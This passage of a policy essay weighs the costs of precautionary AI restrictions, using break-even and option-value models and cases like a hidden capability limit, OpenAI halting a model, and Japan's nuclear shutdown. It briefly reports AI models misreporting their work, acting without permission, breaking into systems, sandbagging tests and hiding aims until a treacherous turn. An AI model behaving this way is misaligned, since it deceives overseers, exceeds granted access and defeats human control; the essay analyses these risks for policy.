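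An unnecessary restriction on AI could divide people in the same way. Those who trust the regulator would see it as proof that AI is being overseen, while those who distrust the regulator would see it as a sign that the technology is dangerous or the government is overbearing. Average trust might hardly change even if the two groups grew further apart in their trust.

### The 1976 swine flu program

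The vaccine pauses responded to a real side effect. The best-known precaution against a disaster that never came is the US swine flu program of 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a new strain of swine flu. Health officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn, but there was no epidemic. The government stopped the program in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

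The program's bad reputation can't show how much damage the false alarm did by itself, because the vaccinations also injured people. Even so, people often cite the program as a warning about how false alarms destroy trust in public health. Some experts had wanted the government to stockpile the vaccine and wait for the virus to spread, which would have prevented the injuries even though the alarm was false.

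Restrictions on AI seldom injure people directly. They are more likely to leave someone without a tool, which is harder to notice than a case of paralysis. The public would therefore probably react less badly to a brief, unnecessary limit on an AI model than it did to the swine flu program. That program is more relevant to emergency measures that could themselves do serious harm, such as suddenly shutting down an AI system that a hospital depends on.

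### Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a limit that users could not see. If someone asked for help developing advanced AI, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but the company's safeguards were designed to make the answer worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the limit in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

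AI researchers found the paragraph within hours and accused Anthropic of secret sabotage. By the next day the company had apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

Most of the anger seems to have been about the secrecy. Fable 5's filters for biology and cybersecurity affected far more people and also drew complaints, but users were told when a weaker model had taken over. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic had cut off his access to its best abilities in an "under the table fashion". Some of the critics were AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

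A hidden limit can make people doubt answers it didn't affect. Suppose that out of every 10,000 answers, 500 are poor for ordinary reasons and 3 are poor because of the limit. The limit causes fewer than 1% of the poor answers, but all 503 users who got them could reasonably wonder whether the limit was the cause. If the limit is visible, only the 3 users it affected have that concern, and they know they should try another tool.

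Hiding the limit may have made it harder to evade. People who can see when a filter blocks them can rephrase their request until it works, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its rules. But the document describing the limit was already public, so determined users knew to look for it.

Making the limit visible did not resolve every objection, because some apply to an open restriction as much as to a secret one. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for advanced AI research while stopping others from doing so. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an effort at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, argued that the limit would hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

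The concealment probably caused the immediate uproar, and the restriction itself led to a longer dispute about who may use advanced AI. No survey separates the two effects. The loudest critics were experts who wanted to use the model, so they may not represent the public. The effect of the hidden limit would have been hard to isolate in any later survey, because the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 began two days after the apology.

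### The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI got a much warmer response on September 28, 2026, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had been days or weeks from releasing the model. It was more capable than its predecessor, but it was less consistently honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with a task without permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

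Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) collects comments for journalists from outside scientists, who largely welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

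This halt was easier to defend than a restriction based on capability alone, because OpenAI could point to things the model had done wrong in tests. A company that restricts a model only for what it can do is like a carmaker that keeps a car off the road for being too fast, although its brakes have always worked. That may be sensible if reckless people would drive it, but the carmaker has to persuade the public of a danger the car has never shown.

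The evidence from testing doesn't prove that the halt was necessary. Baronchelli also said the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The people OpenAI disappointed had never used GPT-6.1, so they had less reason to complain than Fable 5's users, who lost a model they already had.

Scientists who praised the decision did not necessarily trust OpenAI to make the next one. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at the University of Oxford, called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules from governments and thought slowing AI down was beside the point.

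US Senator Chris Van Hollen reacted similarly. In a post that lamplighter (2026) shared in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, he welcomed the cancellation but complained that without mandatory standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions. A halt can therefore improve people's opinion of a decision without making them comfortable with the company's power to decide.

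### Suspicion about motives

If a restriction proves unnecessary, people may look for another motive. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said that Fable 5's hidden limit strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This suspicion is understandable when a company limits its customers' research but not its own. It is less plausible when the company itself loses the most from the restriction, as OpenAI did when it gave up the release of GPT-6.1.

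Governments face the same suspicion. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and reviews of new models could protect the public, but could also be used to punish companies that displease the government. Some observers suspected that the June order against Anthropic was such a punishment. The paper also raises the concern that limits on access concentrate control of AI in a few companies and agencies, but it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

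None of this proves that a particular restriction had a hidden motive. Regulators and companies could still reduce the suspicion by publishing the conditions for a restriction in advance, since a rule written before it is needed is harder to aim at one critic or competitor. Publishing the evidence afterward would also help, though they would have to leave out details that attackers could use.

These suspicions don't mean that most people want fewer restrictions. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But the survey came before the restrictions of 2026 and asked about regulation in general, and someone who wants strict rules for AI in hiring could still be angry when a filter blocks a question about a virus.

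### Trust lost by acting too late

Companies can also lose trust by restricting too little. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

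A tighter limit on what the agent could access might have prevented the breach. Some users would have found it annoying and, if it had worked, might have called it unnecessary. Without it, the breach became a national political issue despite its minor direct effects, and the government began planning stricter rules for AI. A miss can therefore lead to more restrictions later, including excessive ones.

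It isn't clear whether a typical miss reduces trust more than a typical false alarm does. The vaccine surveys suggest that a short pause with a public explanation lowers confidence by a few points for a few weeks, and may raise confidence in the regulator. The only evidence for the Medicare breach is the political reaction, which was partly to the three months of silence. A breach that exposed millions of medical records would presumably have done far more damage than any of the pauses.

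OpenAI could not undo the breach, but it could have reported it in June. That would have carried its own risk of a false alarm, because an urgent warning about an incident with minor effects might have looked exaggerated. Petersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it at first but helped preserve their trust in health authorities. If people react to AI in the same way, an early report would have made Australians more wary of OpenAI's agents but given them less reason to distrust the company in September.

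## When is a restriction that is probably unnecessary still worth its cost?

A restriction that is probably unnecessary can still be worth imposing, because the disaster it is meant to prevent may do far more harm than the restriction would. The decision depends on how likely the disaster is, how much of the danger the restriction removes, and how much harm the restriction does.

### The break-even probability

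Let p be the chance of disaster if nobody restricts the system, L the loss from a disaster, and C the cost of the restriction. Let e be the share of the chance that the restriction removes, so e is 1 if the restriction always works and 0 if it never does. On average the restriction prevents a loss of p × e × L, so it is worth imposing when:

p × e × L > C

Suppose a blackout would cost the region $10 billion (L), and requiring an engineer to approve Linden's changes would cost $100 million (C). If the rule would stop every blackout Linden might cause, it is worth having whenever the chance of one is above 1%, which is how Grace gets 99 false alarms for every real wolf. If tired engineers would catch only a fifth of the changes that would cause a blackout, e is 0.2 and the break-even probability rises to 5%.

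If the chance that Linden was dangerous were 5%, the rule would be a false alarm 19 times in 20. Even when Linden was dangerous, the engineers would usually miss the fatal change, so the rule would prevent a blackout only once in 100 times. The regulator would look foolish or ineffective the other 99 times, though the rule would still break even on average.

C includes forgone benefits, wrongly blocked requests, lost sales and lost trust. But a restriction can also make a disaster more likely. If a failing power line needs attention within two minutes and approval takes ten, the rule could turn a small fault into a regional blackout. Call this extra chance of disaster r. The full cost of the restriction is then C + r × L, and the break-even probability is:

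(C / L + r) / e

With L = 100 and C = 1, the results are:

| Share of the danger removed (e) | r = 0 | r = 0.5% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |

If the danger a restriction removes (p × e) is smaller than the danger it adds (r), the restriction would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks. For an AI company, r includes the chance that, while the company waits, a careless rival takes the lead and causes the disaster.

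### Why waiting for misbehavior can fail

Restricting a system only after it misbehaves would sacrifice very little on average, because harmless systems would rarely trigger the restriction. But this protects people only if a dangerous system misbehaves noticeably while they can still stop it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous, and a restriction imposed in time would remove 80% of the danger. If a dangerous system would cause a loss of L = 100 and the restriction has a cost of C = 1, restricting in advance prevents an average loss of 4, for a net gain of 3. If only one in ten dangerous systems would misbehave early enough for the restriction to work, waiting for misbehavior removes only 8% of the danger (e = 0.08), for a net gain of about 0.4. If nine in ten would, waiting has a net gain of about 3.6 and is better than restricting in advance. The two policies are equally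 good when about 76% of dangerous systems would misbehave early enough.

Some people think the true share is close to zero for the most dangerous systems. If people lose control of a system as soon as it becomes capable enough or gains a powerful enough position, its first serious misbehavior will come too late for them to respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

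This argument assumes that the system understands its situation well enough to hide its aims, that its weaker predecessors do nothing alarming enough to make people act, and that nobody can take back the power it gains.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give AI important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so dangerous systems would fail early.

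Their example fits a system that misunderstands its instructions better than one that behaves well while waiting for a chance to misbehave. For deceptive systems, they rely on developers to detect the deception, and they expect AI to help developers get better at this. Their argument also concerns powers that people choose to grant, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having granted them access.

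The record so far gives some support to waiting until a system misbehaves before restricting it. People survived the Hugging Face breach and acted on the warning, and testing revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before OpenAI released it. These cases show that people can detect the faults of at least some current models. But nobody can count the models whose faults remain undetected, and the record is weak evidence about a future system that is better at recognizing tests. Waiting is much easier to defend when people could contain the worst harm a system might do.

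### Option value

The break-even formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator or company can often decide again later with better information. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until then. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both analyses were about when to develop wild land. Clearing a forest can't be undone, so only preserving it this year leaves the choice open for next year.

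Publishing an open-weight model is similar, because its developer can never withdraw it. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years and then become obsolete. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that publishing it, now or next year, would lead to a loss of 150. Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 on average, while never publishing is worth 0. If those were the only choices, the developer should publish.

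Now suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the tests would show that the model is safe, and the developer would then publish it and gain one year of benefits, worth 10. Otherwise the developer would keep it private and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than the best choice without waiting. This difference is the option value. The delay is worthwhile even though there is a 90% chance that it will be unnecessary.

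The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay has this value only if people learn something from it. If the tests reveal nothing, the developer gives up a year of benefits and faces the same danger. Publishing in the second year would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would never publish and would lose the 5 it could have gained by publishing immediately. If the tests never reject a safe model but catch only half of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 2, which is still less than 5. The tests would have to catch about 71% of dangerous models to justify waiting. A model that hides its abilities during tests therefore weakens the case for a temporary delay, though it may strengthen the case for a longer restriction.

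The size of the option value varies. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica that found a real option value but concluded that other questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world, mattered much more. Another study found a positive value in postponing genetically modified crops in Europe. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility justifies caution in more situations than economists had generally recognized, but not in every situation. It may not justify caution, for example, when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

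### Can people undo a pause?

A pause on AI can do permanent harm, so it is too simple to argue, as people who favor early restrictions often do, that the world can undo a pause but not a catastrophe.

If a pause delays a medicine by a year, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and lifting the pause won't bring them back. If the pause lasts many years, these deaths could become the largest part of C. A company that loses its lead may never regain it. A temporary rule can also become permanent, because officials are reluctant to take the blame for lifting it and companies that have paid to comply may want to keep new competitors out.

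Option value can favor delaying a restriction. The OECD notes that people have used the idea to argue for postponing limits on greenhouse gases, since money spent on an unnecessary policy can't be recovered. But warming can be irreversible too, so a sound analysis has to include both permanent losses.

The chance that a temporary rule becomes permanent can account for most of its expected cost. Suppose an approval rule costs 1 if it stays temporary, but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent and costing 50. Its expected cost is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. If L = 100 and the rule always works, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5.9%.

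People can resume their work after an unnecessary pause and repair part of the damage, but human extinction is irreversible. The difference in reversibility is much smaller for the disasters that most current restrictions address. A region can recover from a blackout and a company from a cyberattack, although some of the harm will be permanent. In those cases, the size of the losses matters more than whether people can undo them.

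### Can a large enough disaster justify anything?

A weakness of the break-even formula is that anyone who wants a restriction can justify it by describing a large enough disaster. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as the restriction, and the restriction would always prevent it without adding any risk, then a one-in-a-million chance of the disaster is enough to justify the restriction.

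In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues accept that being unprepared for dangerous AI would probably do more harm than preparing too early. But they warn that this asymmetry can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending". The harms of precaution are also easy to overlook. Rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, hinder people who use AI for defense, and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never pursued.

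The chance r that a restriction itself causes the disaster limits what a very large loss L can justify. As L grows, the compliance cost C becomes negligible relative to it, and the break-even probability approaches r / e, where e is the share of the danger the restriction removes. If a restriction removes a fifth of the danger and adds a 1% chance of the same disaster, then p, the probability of disaster without the restriction, has to be above 5% for the restriction to be worthwhile, however terrible the disaster would be. Someone who thinks human extinction would be almost infinitely bad can therefore ignore the cost of compliance, but not the chance that the restriction itself would lead to extinction.

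Critics have long argued that precautions carry risks of their own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might be harmful, would therefore forbid precautions too. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people often can't tell in advance which choice is safer and have to find out by trying. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from a think tank that is often skeptical of regulation, applies Wildavsky's ideas to a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It argues that safety and danger come from the same technology, and that society can't adapt to new dangers if no part of it is allowed to take risks.

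Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this could happen with AI. If a government let only a few companies build powerful models, many products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose all of them. In the 2000s, for example, malicious programs spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at those companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Governments might also neglect other defenses.

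These arguments show that r is seldom zero, but they don't show that it is usually larger than p × e. AEI's conclusion that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of safety follows only if what people learn from wide use is worth more than the ability to withdraw a dangerous model. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair software, so the restriction probably reduced the danger.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

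A precaution can cause deaths that nobody notices at the time. An earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, and within 14 months Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because the shutdown made electricity more expensive.

Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of Japan's electricity, and power companies replaced it mostly with imported fossil fuels. Prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions but much less in others that had used little nuclear power. Because the government regulated prices, the researchers could treat the increases as caused by changes in supply rather than household demand. They compared 21 large cities over time and found that a 10% price increase led households to use about 3% less electricity. Most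 homes in Japan use electricity for heating, and freezing weather killed more people where prices had risen more.

Neidell and colleagues attributed at least 1,280 deaths in those cities to higher prices from 2011 to 2014. The cities held 28% of the population, and if the rest of the country had responded the same way, the total would have been over 4,500. The evacuation after the accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and researchers projected that radiation would eventually kill 130 people. Neidell and colleagues therefore concluded that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

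That comparison depends on the national estimate, because 1,280 is slightly less than the accident's total of 1,362. It is also the wrong comparison for judging the decision, because the benefit of the shutdown was the chance of preventing another accident, which the paper did not estimate.

The break-even formula gives a rough test. If another accident would also have killed 1,362 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to offset the 4,500 deaths it caused. Even counting only the deaths in the 21 cities, it would have had to prevent almost one. But if the next accident might have killed 100,000 people, a 4.5% chance of preventing it would have been enough. In terms of lives, the shutdown therefore looks like a mistake unless the next accident could have been far worse than Fukushima. This leaves out other harms, such as contaminated land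 from an accident and air pollution from the shutdown.

The death estimates are uncertain too. Oil prices were high in 2012, so the shutdown may not have caused the whole increase in electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), a revised version of the paper, still finds that the price increases led to more deaths in cold weather, but its abstract no longer compares those deaths with deaths from the accident.

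The cost of a precaution depends partly on how a government carries it out. After the same shutdown, the government urged people to save electricity, and many used less air conditioning. He and Tanaka (2023) studied the effects in *Energy Saving May Kill*. According to eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*, they estimated that this led to 7,710 early deaths a year, about 60% of them in summer. Neidell and colleagues found little effect of heat, but they had tried to separate the effect of higher prices from that of the energy-saving campaigns. Japan might have avoided many of these deaths by shutting down its reactors without asking elderly people to turn off their air conditioners.

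Germany's nuclear phaseout gives a more complete comparison because economists included the accidents it might prevent. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that they estimated the costs at $12.2 billion a year and the benefits at up to $2 billion a year, mostly from avoiding accidents and the cost of handling nuclear waste.

The studies show why C is easy to underestimate. Everyone could see the evacuation, but no doctor could say that a particular patient had died because electricity was expensive. If Linden's slow repairs left people without heat, any resulting deaths would be just as hard to trace to the approval rule. The studies don't show that restrictions on AI do more harm than good. Engineers know much more about how nuclear plants fail than anyone knows about how advanced AI would.

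### What if nobody knows the chance of disaster?

Estimates of p for AI may be badly wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but no similar record or precise model exists for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can reliably measure the benefits people would forgo, and they object to governments limiting freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

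*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why people can either underestimate or overestimate the risk of a disaster. Analysts who rely on past events will miss disasters that have never happened, and nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined. But people may also give too much weight to a vaguely feared disaster that would seem much less likely if someone had to explain how it would happen.

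Under one proposal, one group would write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance experts would estimate the probability and cost of each. Keeping the groups separate should make it harder for the writers to raise the estimate just by telling a frightening story. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government program asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

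Spelling out the steps a scenario requires can considerably lower its estimated probability. If a scenario requires five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is only about 3%. But if there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with that probability, the chance of disaster by at least one of them is about 27%. An analyst who examines one route in detail and forgets the others will underestimate the danger.

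The main advantage of Carpenter and colleagues' method is that people could see which step they disagreed about and look for evidence on it. It would not remove the uncertainty, and the insurers would have little experience of AI disasters to guide them.

The break-even probability is useful even without a precise estimate of p. If it is 1% and everyone's estimates of p fall between 2% and 20%, everyone should support the restriction. If it is 10%, those same estimates lead to different decisions. When estimates range more widely, say from 0.1% to 20%, many restrictions will have break-even probabilities within that range, and the formula can't settle whether to impose them. A regulator who refuses to estimate p but allows a system to run is still acting as if p were below the break-even probability.

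### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some people respond to this uncertainty by demanding evidence of danger before AI is restricted. When California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill in 2024, he said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Seventeen researchers argued more narrowly that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

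*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that demanding proof first favors inaction. Such a demand amounts to setting p at zero in the break-even formula until someone shows that it is higher. The available evidence is also biased. AI companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study problems that are easy to measure and may neglect others. A good record can create false confidence, as it did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

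The paper compares today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what they stand to gain. But tobacco companies' misuse of the argument doesn't make it wrong when others apply it to AI.

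The paper's own proposal is more moderate than this comparison suggests. It separates rules about what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a model, from rules about how they do it, such as a requirement to report safety incidents. The paper accepts that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but considers it a reason to require incident reports, because the reports would provide evidence.

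The paper lists 15 goals for rules of this kind. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, let independent experts assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. The paper calls the downside of registration practically negligible, since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

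That is probably true of registration alone, but 15 requirements together would be harder for a small company to meet than for a large one. Applying them only to models that cost a lot to train would avoid much of this problem. The break-even probability for such rules should still be far lower than for a pause, because they would do much less harm if they proved unnecessary.

Rules on reporting and outside access can also improve later decisions. In the example of the open-weight model, if tests catch only half of dangerous models, the developer should publish immediately, for an average gain of 5. If better reporting and outside access raised that share to 90%, waiting for the tests would bring an average gain of 7.6. The better tests would therefore be worth 2.6, even if this model turned out to be harmless.

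Despite their doubts about catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more research on risks. The two sides therefore disagree much less about gathering evidence than about what a government may restrict before it has that evidence.

### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting a restriction

A restriction is easier to justify if a false alarm will end soon. The approval rule described earlier costs 1 if it is temporary and 50 if it becomes permanent. An expiry date that cut the chance of permanence from 10% to 1% would reduce the average cost from 5.9 to about 1.5. If the rule always works, the probability of disaster needed to justify it would fall from 5.9% to about 1.5%.

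Preset conditions for lifting a restriction before it expires can also save money. Suppose a rule costs 1 a year and researchers can clear a harmless system after one year. The false alarm costs 1 if the regulator has promised to lift the rule at that point, but 5 if it has promised nothing and takes four more years to decide. Developers who know the conditions can also work out which tests are worth paying for. The US order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern, so at first the company had little way of knowing what evidence would get the order lifted.

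However, an automatic expiry date can make a restriction less effective. If Linden were waiting for its treacherous turn, the approval rule would only delay the blackout until the rule expired. A condition such as "no incidents for twelve months" has the same weakness.

Better conditions for lifting the rule rely on evidence other than Linden's behavior under it. The regulator could promise to lift the rule once the power company has installed a mechanical breaker that stops a fault from spreading, and an independent team, given full control of Linden's account, has tried and failed to cause a regional blackout.

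Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reconsidering policy but warn against letting them determine the response automatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people may disagree about what it means when an AI system crosses it. A condition for lifting a restriction can fail in the same way, for instance if developers train a model to pass the test.

A sensible compromise is to set a deadline for the regulator to review the evidence and publish a decision, and to choose in advance what happens if it misses the deadline. A filter that mainly inconveniences users could lapse automatically. A limit on a system that might escape human control could stay in force, but the regulator would have to explain what evidence was still missing and set a new deadline.

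## How much would years of delay cost, and what would they have to achieve?

Most restrictions on AI so far have lasted days or weeks, and losing Fable 5 for 19 days made little measurable difference to programmers' work. A pause of several years could do far more harm, because it might postpone cures, economic growth and longer lives. Nobody can measure these losses because the systems that might bring such benefits don't exist yet. Philosophers and economists have modeled the trade-off instead, and their answers range from launching immediately to waiting for millions of years.

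### Deaths during a delay

About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion now alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would let those 60 million people die, while extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost.

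This is an upper bound, because no technology would stop every death from the day it appeared. Treatments need trials, factories and doctors, and people would still die in accidents and wars. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would need to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Reduction in extinction risk needed for a 1-year delay | For a 5-year delay | For a 10-year delay |
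|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 points | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| A tenth | 0.075 points | 0.375 points | 0.75 points |

Whether a delay saves more lives than it loses depends on its length as well as the size of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. If the halt removed that whole risk and AI would otherwise prevent every death, a halt of about 13 years would lose as many lives as it could be expected to save, counting only people alive today. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the figure would be about 130 years.

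The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although many of the people who die each year are old. If AI would give each of them only ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19. If AI could instead keep people young for centuries, the figure would stay at 0.75, because those who died waiting would lose as many years as those who died in an extinction.

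The total should also exclude deaths that weaker AI could prevent, if people can still use that AI during the pause. A ban on training new systems would not stop a laboratory from using its existing models to look for drugs.

Lost growth is easier to make up than lost lives. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, and a pause delays this by five years. Ten years from now, incomes would be 1.8 times today's level instead of 2.6 times, a loss of almost a third. Incomes would reach 2.6 times today's level about four years later, but people who died in the meantime would never get that benefit.

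### If future generations count

If people who don't exist yet count as much as those who do, the case for speed looks overwhelming at first. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

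Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

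That exchange rate assumes that humanity survives the wait, but nuclear war or an engineered disease could cause extinction first, and advanced AI might help prevent either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time danger of launching a superintelligent AI against these background risks. If they add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is much higher than one point per 10 million years, but much lower than 0.75 points a year. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational even for humanity as a whole.

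Few governments would act on Bostrom's argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce the risk of extinction, which a democratic government can't ask of its voters. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

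### If only people alive today count

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because it harms people who exist, not because it prevents others from being born. Speed matters much more on that view, because people alive now could die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026) developed this into a series of models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had not given up the earlier argument, but in the new paper he considered only what would be best for people who already exist.

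The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when:

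(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

This threshold is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. Looking only at averages also makes the gamble seem better than it is for most people. At a 90% risk, life expectancy after a launch would be 140 years, but nine times out of ten everyone would die immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept an even chance of dying now or living twice as long, and his later models account for this caution.

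A choice between now and never is also the wrong one for judging a pause. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of a launch shrinks by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, and the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best not to wait. It gives these results:

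| Risk of extinction today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, unless the danger is extreme. If research is very productive, a few years are enough. The wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly.

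Even the best delay can leave a large risk of extinction. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%. Waiting another year would cut it by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a successful launch would have saved nearly all of them.

That 2.5% is much too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people face the same risk of death at every age, with 40 years left on average. Only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most are far from old age. Putting 0.75% into the same formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. But 0.75% is too low for the whole delay, since people alive today will age and die at a higher rate. The best delay in this example is probably between 9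 and 20 years, which is a long pause even when future generations are given no weight.

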